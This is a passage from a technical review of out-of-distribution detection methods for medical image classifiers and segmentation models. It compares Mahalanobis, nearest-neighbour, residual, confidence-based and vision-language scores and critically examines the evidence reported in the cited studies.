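Here N is the number of reference cases and $y_i$ is the label of case i. Sharing the matrix keeps the estimate stable when some classes have few cases. It also assumes that every class is Gaussian and has the same variances and correlations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of a network trained on photographs and rejected normality for each class at the 5% level. With a large sample, such a test rejects normality even when the departure from it is small, so this result alone does not show how much harm the assumption does.

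Mahalanobis distance can also fail on near-OOD cases. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used a network trained on 100 categories of small photographs to detect photographs from 10 other categories, with an AUROC of 75%. They split the distance into its d terms and found that OOD images had clearly larger values than ID images only in the 120 directions with the highest variance. The values were similar in the remaining directions, and summing these uninformative terms obscured the difference.

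Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance $D_0^2$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all reference cases regardless of class:

$$S_{rel}(x) = \min_c D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z)$$

Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both terms, so they cancel out. This raised the AUROC to 81%. The AUROC rose more, from 75% to 92%, for a pretrained language network detecting requests outside its known topics. For an image network that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on the 100 categories, the AUROC fell from 94% to 93%. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

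For a medical model with few classes, the cancellation removes too much. The covariance around the overall mean equals the shared covariance plus a term for the differences between the class means. With K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 directions, and everything else cancels exactly. If the classes are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the relative distance depends only on the case's position along the axis that separates the two. A knee X-ray can differ from every chest X-ray in hundreds of other ways without affecting the score. Ren and colleagues used photographs with 10 or 100 categories, so their results are weak evidence about models with two.

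### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and disregards their lengths:

$$\cos(z,\mu_c) = \frac{z^T\mu_c}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}, \qquad S(x) = 1 - \max_c \cos(z,\mu_c)$$

The method needs no covariance matrix, so it works with few reference cases. It assumes that a vector's length carries no useful information and that all features are equally important. A case at (20, 20) therefore gets the same score as one at (2, 2), and correlation between features doesn't affect the score. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of OOD tests on photographs, describes a variant that converts the similarities to all classes into shares that add up to 1. A case that is about equally similar to every class then gets a high OOD score.

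The k-nearest-neighbour distance also avoids the covariance matrix and makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th closest reference case as the score:

$$u = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad S(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)}\rVert$$

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the closest neighbours are also those with the highest cosine similarity. The method handles the portable and fixed X-ray machines correctly if their images form separate groups after scaling, because an image between the two groups has no close neighbours.

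Without scaling, the miss rate in the experiments (the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images) rose by about 61 percentage points. ID photographs tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD photographs, and long vectors can lie far apart even if they point in similar directions.

The choice of k depends on the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. When they kept a random 1% of the images and reduced k to 10, the miss rate rose only from 38% to 39%. In medicine, small subgroups make the choice harder. If the reference set contains 30 patients with a spinal implant and k is 50, the 50th neighbour of a new patient with an implant must be someone without one, so the new patient may be flagged. If k is 1, a single knee X-ray misfiled among the chest images can keep other knee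 X-rays from being flagged.

On ImageNet, using the same network, the Mahalanobis distance missed 63% of OOD images and nearest neighbours missed 38%. The advantage of nearest neighbours was less consistent on smaller photographs. With an ordinarily trained network, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house-number pictures, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but it missed 68% of a set of scenes, compared with 19%.

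### The residual score

The residual score uses only the directions in which ID features vary least. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, sort the directions of the ID features by variance and call the first D of them the principal space. If the columns of the matrix R are the remaining directions, the score is the length of the feature vector's projection onto them:

$$S(x) = \lVert R^T(z-o)\rVert$$

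The origin o can be the mean of the reference features. Wang and colleagues instead choose a point that removes the constant terms from the classifier's final layer. For networks with 768 to 2,048 features, *In or Out?* follows their advice to keep 512 directions in the principal space.

In the two-feature example with D = 1, the principal space is the direction (1, 1). The image at (2, 2) has a residual of 0 and the one at (2, −2) has a residual of 2.8. But an image at (20, 20) also has a residual of 0, although it lies far from every ID case. The method relies on OOD cases lying outside the principal space, so it misses those that are far from the ID cases but within that space. It also uses no information about classes. Wang and colleagues attribute its weaker results on pictures of plants and animals to this, because those pictures require fine distinctions between categories.

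The methods differ in how much data the monitor must store. The table assumes 10,000 reference cases, 512 features and two classes.

| Method | What the monitor stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Two class means | 1,000 |
| Residual, 256 principal directions | Origin and the other 256 directions | 132,000 |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian or shared covariance | One or two means, one inverse matrix | 263,000 |
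| Relative Mahalanobis | Three means, two inverse matrices | 526,000 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of every reference case | 5,120,000 |

The largest entry takes only about 20 megabytes. Privacy can be a bigger obstacle than size because nearest-neighbour methods store a feature vector for every training image, as Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) note in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A company selling such a monitor would have to supply hospitals with data derived from individual patients.

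### Too many features, too few cases

Adding features can make the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive. For d Gaussian features, the squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 512 features, the squared distance for ID cases has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32.

Suppose a rare disease shifts a case's features by five standard deviations in only one direction. This adds 25 to the squared distance, which already has a standard deviation of 32 among ID cases. At a threshold that flags 5% of ID cases, the monitor catches only about 20% of patients with the disease. A check on that one direction, with the same false alarm rate, would catch nearly all of them.

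A small change in every direction has a much larger effect. A shift of one standard deviation in each of the 512 directions adds 512 to the squared distance, which is 16 times the squared distance's own standard deviation. A new scanner may alter many features slightly, while a new disease may strongly alter only a few. This could explain why, according to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the Mahalanobis distance usually does well when the context of the images changes and badly when their medical content does.

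The covariance matrix has to be estimated from the reference cases, and with 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries. The deviations of n cases from their mean span at most n − 1 dimensions. So if there are no more cases than features, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction, and the estimated matrix has no inverse.

A good estimate needs many more cases than features. With 1,000 reference cases and 512 Gaussian features, the reference cases have an average squared distance of about 512, but new ID cases average about 1,050. By chance, the reference cases vary too little in some directions, and the inverse matrix gives these directions too much weight. A threshold set on the reference cases would flag nearly every new patient, so step 3 of the procedure needs separate ID cases. With 10,000 reference cases, new ID cases average about 540.

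A common fix is to add a small constant to the variance of every feature, which limits the weight of any direction. In the two-feature example, adding 0.1 raises the variances along the two directions to 2.0 and 0.2. The distance of the image at (2, −2) falls from 8.9 to 6.3, while the distance of the image at (2, 2) stays near 2. As the constant grows, the directions are weighted more equally and the ranking of cases approaches a ranking by Euclidean distance.

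### Fewer dimensions: results from liver segmentation

Segmentation networks for 3D scans can have far more features than training cases. In *Lifelong Learning in the Clinical Open World*, González (2023) used distances in a low-dimensional latent space to find scans on which such networks fail without warning. According to Woodland and colleagues, González's earlier method averaged neighbouring features until fewer than 10,000 remained. This can still be many more than the number of training scans.

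Woodland and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the features of four models that outline the liver on MRI or CT scans. They took the features from the bottleneck, the most compressed layer of the network. They labeled a scan OOD if the model's Dice score on it was below 95%, regardless of the scan's origin. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total size of both. For one model, only a single scan reached 95%, so they lowered the limit to 80%. An AUROC in this study therefore measures how well an OOD score separates badly segmented scans from well segmented ones.

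The full bottleneck features of the first model were practically unusable for the Mahalanobis distance. Inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours, and the result filled 75.5 gigabytes, which at eight bytes per number implies nearly 100,000 features. The model's 337 training scans had an average distance of 1,203, while test scans averaged about 1.5 billion whether the model had segmented them well or badly. With so few training scans, all but 336 directions should have an estimated variance of zero, so the large test distances probably came from dividing by rounding errors.

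The remedies were average pooling (replacing neighbouring values with their mean), principal component analysis, UMAP and nearest neighbours. UMAP is a nonlinear method that arranges cases in a few dimensions so that similar cases stay close together. The table gives each method's AUROC, in per cent, at its best setting.

| Liver model | Failures among test scans | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, pooled | Mahalanobis, principal components | Mahalanobis, UMAP | Neighbours, all features | Neighbours, pooled |
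|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, first model | 14 of 27 | 48 | 82 | 93 | 77 | 87 | 94 |
| MRI, more training data | 7 of 352 | 53 | 64 | 85 | 68 | 76 | 87 |
| MRI, other network type | 349 of 352 | 69 | 85 | 96 | 82 | 96 | 98 |
| CT | 22 of 248 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 68 | 52 | 54 |

Reducing the features with principal component analysis made the Mahalanobis distance useful on all three MRI models and cut the calculation for the first model from over two and a half hours to three seconds. Nearest neighbours worked reasonably well on the MRI models even with all features, and better after pooling. The paper's results show that nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance on pooled MRI features, although one sentence in its discussion states the opposite.

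These values are probably optimistic, because Woodland and colleagues selected the best setting of each method by its AUROC on the test scans. The third row includes only three well-segmented scans, so moving one of them could change the AUROC considerably. On CT, no distance method exceeded 68%, and the model's output confidence did slightly better.

The best k for the first model was 256, out of 337 training scans. With k this large, the score mostly measures how far a scan lies from the bulk of the training data, rather than from its closest neighbours. This may be why nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance on principal components gave such similar results.

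Reducing the features also lets developers plot their data. In the first version of the study, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), two principal components were enough to separate scans from different institutions. In the later study, 26 training scans lay far from the rest, and a physician judged their resolution poor. Both distance methods gave very high scores to six test scans of one patient with a large liver tumour and missing parts of the liver. The model's Dice scores on these scans varied widely, so the model did not always fail on unusual scans.

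### Normalising the length of the features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined why the Mahalanobis distance works well with some networks and badly with others. Müller and Hein found that feature vectors often varied far more in length, both within and between classes, than a Gaussian model with shared covariance allows. In the affected networks, images with short vectors got low OOD scores and images with long vectors got high ones, whether the images were ID or OOD.

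The method can therefore miss very simple images. A picture in a single colour activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector is short and its score is low. A blank X-ray from a failed exposure could pass for the same reason. Müller and Hein tested three networks on 17 types of artificial image, such as noise, and counted the detector as failing on a type if it missed at least 10% of the images. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 types with one network, 10 with another and 14 with the third.

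To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and the covariance matrix, and do the same with each new case. After this change, none of the three networks failed on any of the 17 types. Across 44 networks trained to classify photographs, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. Two of the three exceptions shared a training recipe that already produced feature vectors of fairly similar lengths.

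The length of the feature vectors also affects how the Mahalanobis distance compares with nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues got their best results from a network trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. For a network of this type, Müller and Hein report miss rates of 95.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for the Mahalanobis distance after normalisation. Part of the difference between nearest neighbours on normalised features and the Mahalanobis distance on raw ones therefore comes from normalisation. Averaged over the 44 networks, nearest neighbours missed 48.9% of OOD images, more than either version of the Mahalanobis distance.

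### Mahalanobis distance on the residual

Müller and Hein used only photographs. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, compared their method with others on medical images and added one that combines the residual score with the Mahalanobis distance. They train a small autoencoder on the feature vectors of ID cases instead of on the images. If $\hat z$ is the reconstruction of z, the score is

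$$r = z - \hat z, \qquad S(x) = r^T\,\Sigma_r^{-1}\,r$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals of ID cases. Unlike the plain reconstruction error, this score gives more weight to errors in directions in which the autoencoder normally makes only small ones. The method needs no class labels. With a linear autoencoder, it would keep only those terms of the Mahalanobis sum that belong to the directions outside the principal space.

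The tests used features from a network trained on general images and covered three kinds of medical data. On microscope images of tumour cells, the OOD cases ranged from other scanners to other tumours and unrelated cell samples. On chest X-rays, adults were ID and children were the shifted group. On skin images, one group of lesions was ID and another, which includes melanoma, was OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

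| Method | Cells, other scanners | Cells, near-OOD | Cells, far-OOD | Children's X-rays | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, equal weights | 86.5 | 77.8 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.9 | 80.1 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 57.4 | 83.8 |
| Residual score | 92.1 | 82.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
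| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |

Replacing equal weights with the Mahalanobis distance improved the autoencoder by more than four percentage points on average. MaRS outperformed Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points. Di Salvo and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their test compared three runs of MaRS on each of five tasks with Mahalanobis++, which gives the same result every time, so the 15 comparisons are not independent. The residual score, which doesn't require training an autoencoder, came within one point of MaRS.

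All the methods recognised most of the children's X-rays, which suggests that feature distances could catch the misrouted child if the age in the header is wrong. But the adult and child images came from separate collections, so the scores may partly reflect differences in equipment or processing. On skin lesions, the best AUROC was 59%, close to chance. The skin task had only 1,535 training images, or about two per feature with a larger version of the network, which computes 768 features instead of 384. That is about the same ratio as in the example where distances doubled for new cases. Di Salvo and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ generally got worse on skin images and X-rays with the larger networks, while MaRS was more stable.

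The studies disagree about which directions a monitor should keep. Principal component analysis keeps those with the highest variance, which worked for Woodland and colleagues' MRI models. Ren and colleagues also found their near-OOD signal in the high-variance directions. Di Salvo and colleagues examined residuals and found that unrelated cell samples stood out more in the low-variance directions. In the two-feature example, keeping only the first principal component would move the image at (2, −2) exactly to the mean. A developer who reduces the features can therefore compute the residual as a second score to catch cases that are unusual only in the removed directions.

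## Which features to measure: layers, encoders and output confidence

A distance between feature vectors can reveal only differences that the features encode. If a network computes the same vector for a chest X-ray with a pacemaker as for one without, no distance formula can separate the two. If only a few features encode the pacemaker, ordinary variation in the rest can hide it. The choice of network and layer can therefore matter more than the choice of formula.

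### Early layers and the last hidden layer

The first layers of an image classifier respond to small patterns such as edges, local contrast or the colour of a tissue stain, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last hidden layer feeds the final classification step, so training shapes it to hold whatever separates the classes, such as shadows in the lungs for a pneumonia classifier. Training does not reward this layer for recording a pacemaker, and may even reward it for discarding contrast differences between scanners, since the same disease should get the same answer on any machine.

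In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Harry Anthony and Konstantinos Kamnitsas computed the distance after every operation in a network instead of only at the last hidden layer. They tested it on chest X-rays with grey squares or white rings pasted onto them. The distance detected the squares best in early layers and poorly at the last hidden layer, while it detected the rings best at a different depth. When they tuned a weighted sum of all layers to detect one artefact, it became worse at detecting the other.

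They then tested real differences between patients. They trained one classifier to recognise fluid around the lungs in patients without any implanted or attached device, and used patients with pacemakers as OOD cases. They trained another for the same task on men only, with women as OOD cases. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for two types of network.

| Where the score comes from | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Women, ResNet18 | Women, VGG16 |
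|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 58.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Distance, sum of all layers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Distance, sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Distance, best single layer | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

The last hidden layer, the usual choice in the literature, was only slightly better than chance, and leaving it out of the sum improved detection every time. The results in the bottom row are optimistic because finding the best layer required the OOD images. The best layers for pacemakers and for women were both in the second half of the network, so a developer cannot assume that early layers are always best for changes in appearance.

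Since nobody knows which change will come next, Anthony and Kamnitsas propose several detectors at different depths. They divide the network into four blocks and compute one score for each block b:

$$S_b(x) = \sum_{l \in b} \frac{D_l(x) - m_l}{s_l}$$

Here $D_l$ is the Mahalanobis score at layer l, and $m_l$ and $s_l$ are its mean and standard deviation over the training images. The monitor flags a case if any block's score exceeds its threshold. For pacemakers and women together, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD cases classified correctly) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of the scores. Both the thresholds and the weights were tuned on OOD images, so a hospital should expect lower accuracy from either method. Extra detectors also add false alarms. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary images would together flag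 19%, and to keep the total at 5%, each could flag only about 1.3%.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

A monitor can also use the classifier's output. The final layer computes one number per class, the logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely class. The energy score combines all the logits. Written so that higher values indicate more unusual cases, the two OOD scores are

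$$S_{MSP}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad S_{energy}(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

Suppose a classifier with two classes returns these logits for three images:

| Logits | Maximum probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 95% | −10.05 |
| 3 and 0 | 95% | −3.05 |
| 0 and −3 | 95% | −0.05 |

The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so it is the same for all three images. The energy also depends on the logits' overall size, so it would distinguish the third image from the other two. Energy works for detecting unfamiliar images if they produce small logits.

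Both scores can fail on the same image. Suppose the log-odds of pneumonia are twice the value of a feature that responds to white areas low in the image. On chest X-rays the feature ranges from −2 to 2, so the probability never exceeds about 98%. The dense bone in a knee X-ray might raise the feature to 5, making the log-odds 10 and the probability 99.995%. The logit is also large, so the energy looks normal. The final layer extrapolates a rule that held for chests, and the training set had no images with feature values that high to correct it.

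A prediction can be uncertain even when the case is typical. Radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow in an otherwise typical X-ray, and a good classifier should return a probability near 50% for it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with ID photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Output scores separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and several OOD sets, the scores missed on average more than 60% of OOD images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

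Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared output scores with feature distances. They trained classifiers on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without text annotations, then tested them on 250 skin images with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. They measured each score's AUROC for detecting the artefacts and for separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones. The table gives both AUROCs for ResNet18, in per cent.

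| Score | Rulers | Wrong skin diagnoses | Annotations | Wrong ultrasound diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Energy | 48.5 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 69.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, early layer | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, early layer | 70.2 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 50.5 |

Output confidence hardly detected the artefacts. In some images, the ruler made the classifier more confident, possibly because it resembled a pattern that accompanied one of the diagnoses in training. But confidence was better than distance at finding wrong diagnoses, especially on ultrasound. Relative distance did worse than ordinary distance, as expected for models with only two or three classes. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose an early layer because previous work had found rulers easiest to detect there, but a layer can't be chosen this way for an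 unknown artefact.

They also edited the artefact out of every test image and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Filtering by confidence raised accuracy, but among the remaining images with artefacts, a larger share of the diagnoses were correct only because of the artefact. Such a classifier will lose accuracy if doctors start placing rulers next to different lesions. Filtering by distance removed more of the images that were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact, but could lower accuracy on the rest. Applying both filters in turn gave the most trustworthy predictions but withheld more of them.

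### Encoders trained for another purpose

A monitor with a separate encoder does not have to rely on features learned for the classifier's task. The encoder can be trained by self-supervision, which takes its training signal from the images themselves. One form, contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its brightness, and trains the network to give the copies similar vectors and other images different ones. Another form hides part of an image and trains the network to predict it. Image-text training instead teaches the network to match each image with its caption or report.

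These methods don't need a diagnosis for each image, but each determines what the encoder records. If the altered copies differ in brightness, the encoder learns to ignore brightness and may miss a change in exposure.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) supports this caution with experiments on small photographs. No single encoder with nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 94% on all four benchmarks. One encoder failed to detect changes in appearance when the ID set had 10 categories, but was the best at detecting new categories when the ID set had 100. Features from ordinary classifiers could be worse. The Mahalanobis distance on features from a classifier trained on the 100 categories detected pictures of faces with an AUROC of 28%, so it usually rated faces as more typical than the ID photographs.

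The encoder also affects which formula works best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared many pretrained networks on photographs and found that the relative Mahalanobis distance helped most for networks that had not been fine-tuned on the ID categories. For medical images, the best evidence for general encoders comes from Di Salvo and colleagues, who used frozen features (computed without further training) and identified most children's X-rays but few unfamiliar skin lesions.

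### Comparing images with written descriptions

A vision-language model has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a matching image and description have similar vectors. A user can therefore describe the known classes in words instead of training a classifier. Maximum concept matching, a common OOD score for these models, compares the image with a description of each class. With $s_k$ as the cosine similarity to description k, the score is

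$$S(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. The formula is a softmax, so an image that doesn't closely resemble any description can still get a confident match if it resembles one slightly more than the others.

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this score with models for eye, chest and tissue images in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI. Each task had two ID classes. The OOD images showed other diseases or organs, were a different kind of medical image, or were everyday photographs. Besides plain class names, the researchers used descriptions at five levels of detail, covering features such as anatomy and lesion shape. The last column shows a method that also learned from 50 ID images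 per class. Values are AUROC in per cent.

| OOD images | Class names | Five levels | Five levels, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye: other diseases | 53.9 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Eye: ultra-wide-field camera | 42.4 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| Eye: everyday photographs | 76.4 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Chest: COVID-19 pneumonia | 53.7 | 71.1 | 77.9 |
| Chest: CT instead of X-ray | 75.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Chest: everyday photographs | 62.9 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
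| Lung tissue: another cancer type | 55.9 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Lung tissue: colon instead | 39.8 | 37.5 | 49.9 |
| Lung tissue: everyday photographs | 51.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

Detailed descriptions improved the detection of other diseases in all three fields, but the remaining results were erratic. The chest model did worse than chance on everyday photographs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to medical models confidently assigning all such photographs to one class. A general image-text model that could not recognise the diseases detected the photographs with an AUROC of 99%.

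In the published reviews, a reviewer criticised the inconsistent gains, and Ju and colleagues replied that their training strategy consistently helps in the clinically relevant cases, particularly changes of appearance. The table only partly supports this, since the result for colon tissue stayed at chance and training lowered the result for the ultra-wide-field camera by 25 points. The comparison also included no feature distances, so it does not show whether text descriptions improve on the Mahalanobis distance computed with the same image encoder.

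In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine image features at several scales and train with artificial OOD samples that are hard to distinguish from known diseases. Their method outperformed existing ones on three public datasets.

### Features from around the tumour

Features averaged over a whole scan can drown out a small lesion. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, therefore measure features only around the regions that a model outlines as tumour. The model had been pretrained by self-supervision on 10,432 CT scans and then trained on 317 lung cancer scans. Their method, RF-Deep, works as follows:

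1. Run the segmentation model and cut four cubes, each 128 millimetres wide, around the tumours it outlines.
2. Take features from all five stages of its encoder and average each feature over the cube, which gives 1,488 numbers.
3. Train a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees, to separate lung cancer scans from known OOD scans.
4. Average the forest's OOD probabilities over the cubes of a new scan.

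The ID test set had 140 lung cancer scans. The OOD sets contained chest scans with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), chest scans of patients without COVID-19, and abdominal scans with kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. Values are AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | Embolism | No COVID-19 | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
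| Mahalanobis distance, same encoder features | 87.3 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Random forest, hand-designed shape and texture features | 88.7 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| RF-Deep | 95.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RF-Deep, tested OOD set left out of training | 91.2 | 91.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance alone was sufficient for abdominal scans. On the other chest scans, the random forest scored about nine points higher with the same features, because it could learn from OOD examples which features to use. This gain shrank when the forest had not been trained on the tested condition. At a threshold accepting 95% of ID scans, the share of embolism scans it missed rose from 15% to 26%.

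The confidence intervals of RF-Deep and the hand-designed features overlap on the patients without COVID-19 (89.9 to 96.0 and 87.1 to 94.4), although Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan state that RF-Deep's intervals do not overlap with those of any other method. Each condition came from a separate collection of scans, so the forest may have learned differences in equipment as well as disease. The model outlined no tumour in about 10% of OOD scans, which leaves nothing to measure, although a missing outline is itself suspicious when the patient has confirmed lung cancer.

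With only 20 ID and 20 OOD training scans, the method exceeded an average AUROC of 90%. A hospital could collect 20 misrouted abdominal scans.

### DIsoN: training a network to isolate one case

Nearest-neighbour methods need stored data from the training patients at the hospital. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, compare a new image with the original training images without moving either. Their method measures how quickly a small network learns to tell the new image from the training images:

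1. The developer and the hospital start with the same network, which uses the deployed classifier's feature layers.
2. The developer trains its copy to output 0 for the training images, while the hospital trains its copy to output 1 for the new image.
3. The hospital sends its parameters $\theta_H$ to the developer, who combines them with its own parameters $\theta_D$ and returns the result: $\theta = 0.8\,\theta_D + 0.2\,\theta_H$.
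4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the combined network has recognised the new image five times in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.

An unusual image should be easy to isolate, so needing few rounds indicates an OOD case. The hospital randomly crops and alters the image during training, because the network could otherwise memorise any image quickly. Without these alterations, the AUROC on skin images fell by about 14 points. The final version compares the new image only with training images of its predicted class.

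Wagner and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over seven near-OOD and two far-OOD tasks for the tissue images.

| Method | Pacemakers | Rulers on skin | Ultrasound annotations | Tissue, near-OOD | Tissue, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.4 | 61.5 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 81.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5 | 72.7 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 90.4 |
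| Best other method in each column | 77.7 | 83.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 99.4 |
| DIsoN | 83.9 | 88.0 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 98.3 |

Unlike DIsoN, the best other methods require developers to retrain the deployed classifier with a special objective. DIsoN's lead over the Mahalanobis distance may partly reflect the choice of layer. On the same ultrasound collection, Anthony and Kamnitsas obtained 77.1% with the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer, well above DIsoN's 66.6%. On the skin images, however, DIsoN still scored higher, with 88.0% against their 76.9%.

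At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, DIsoN still missed 61% of the pacemakers. It also takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image, or 11 to 67 hours of computing for 1,000 X-rays. The hospital keeps its image, but parameters trained on a single image can contain information about it, so exchanging them would still need a privacy review.

### The objection that the features answer another question

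Li and colleagues argue that no choice of distance can fix a detector built on an ordinary classifier, because training on ID classes doesn't push a network to learn features that distinguish OOD inputs from those classes. Even if the network does learn such features, they add, nobody can tell which ones they are without examples of the OOD inputs.

In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. To recognise cats, the network only had to separate them from vehicles, and features that do this also fit dogs. Similarly, a classifier that separates pneumonia from healthy lungs could produce features for a tumour that overlap with those of pneumonia or healthy lungs.

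Li and colleagues also estimated how much information larger networks retain. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labeled features from both ID and OOD photographs, then tested it on further photographs. It could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from the ID photographs. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate photographs that a linear one cannot.

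In another experiment with the same networks, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD features together and chose the number of components, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best components for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot select them once and reuse them for every kind of change.

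### How far the replies go

Separate encoders address part of the first objection, because a network trained on many kinds of images records more information than a single classifier needs. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps. But even with the largest encoder they tested, which was trained by self-supervision on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hard OOD set was more than five points below perfect. Existing OOD scores performed much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features caused much of that gap.

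Measuring several layers recovers information that the last hidden layer has lost. The pacemaker results show that an ordinary classifier can contain a usable signal in other layers, which the dog experiment did not examine. The simple sum that excluded the last hidden layer reached 67% to 71% without selecting a layer for each change. Reaching 75% or more required OOD images, as expected from the second objection.

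RF-Deep addresses that objection by training on OOD examples. Li and colleagues warn that this works only if the examples resemble future cases. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. RF-Deep performed better on conditions it had not seen, though its training set still included another chest condition. Hospitals can collect examples of foreseeable errors, such as misrouted scans, but not of diseases that nobody has described.

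A monitor can reasonably ignore a pacemaker that leaves the diagnosis unchanged, since flagging it would only waste time. But even if a monitor need only catch inputs that harm the task, the detector in the dog experiment failed, because every dog received a wrong label and the detector missed most of them. A correct diagnosis also does not always make an input safe to ignore, since some correct diagnoses depended on a ruler.

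The best score for catching errors depends on the model. Confidence was better than distance for the skin and ultrasound classifiers. For Woodland and colleagues' liver models, distances in reduced features identified failed segmentations well on MRI but poorly on CT. A developer can find out which score works better before deployment by testing both on labelled local cases, including some the model gets wrong.

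## How detectors of single unusual cases are tested, and what the tests show

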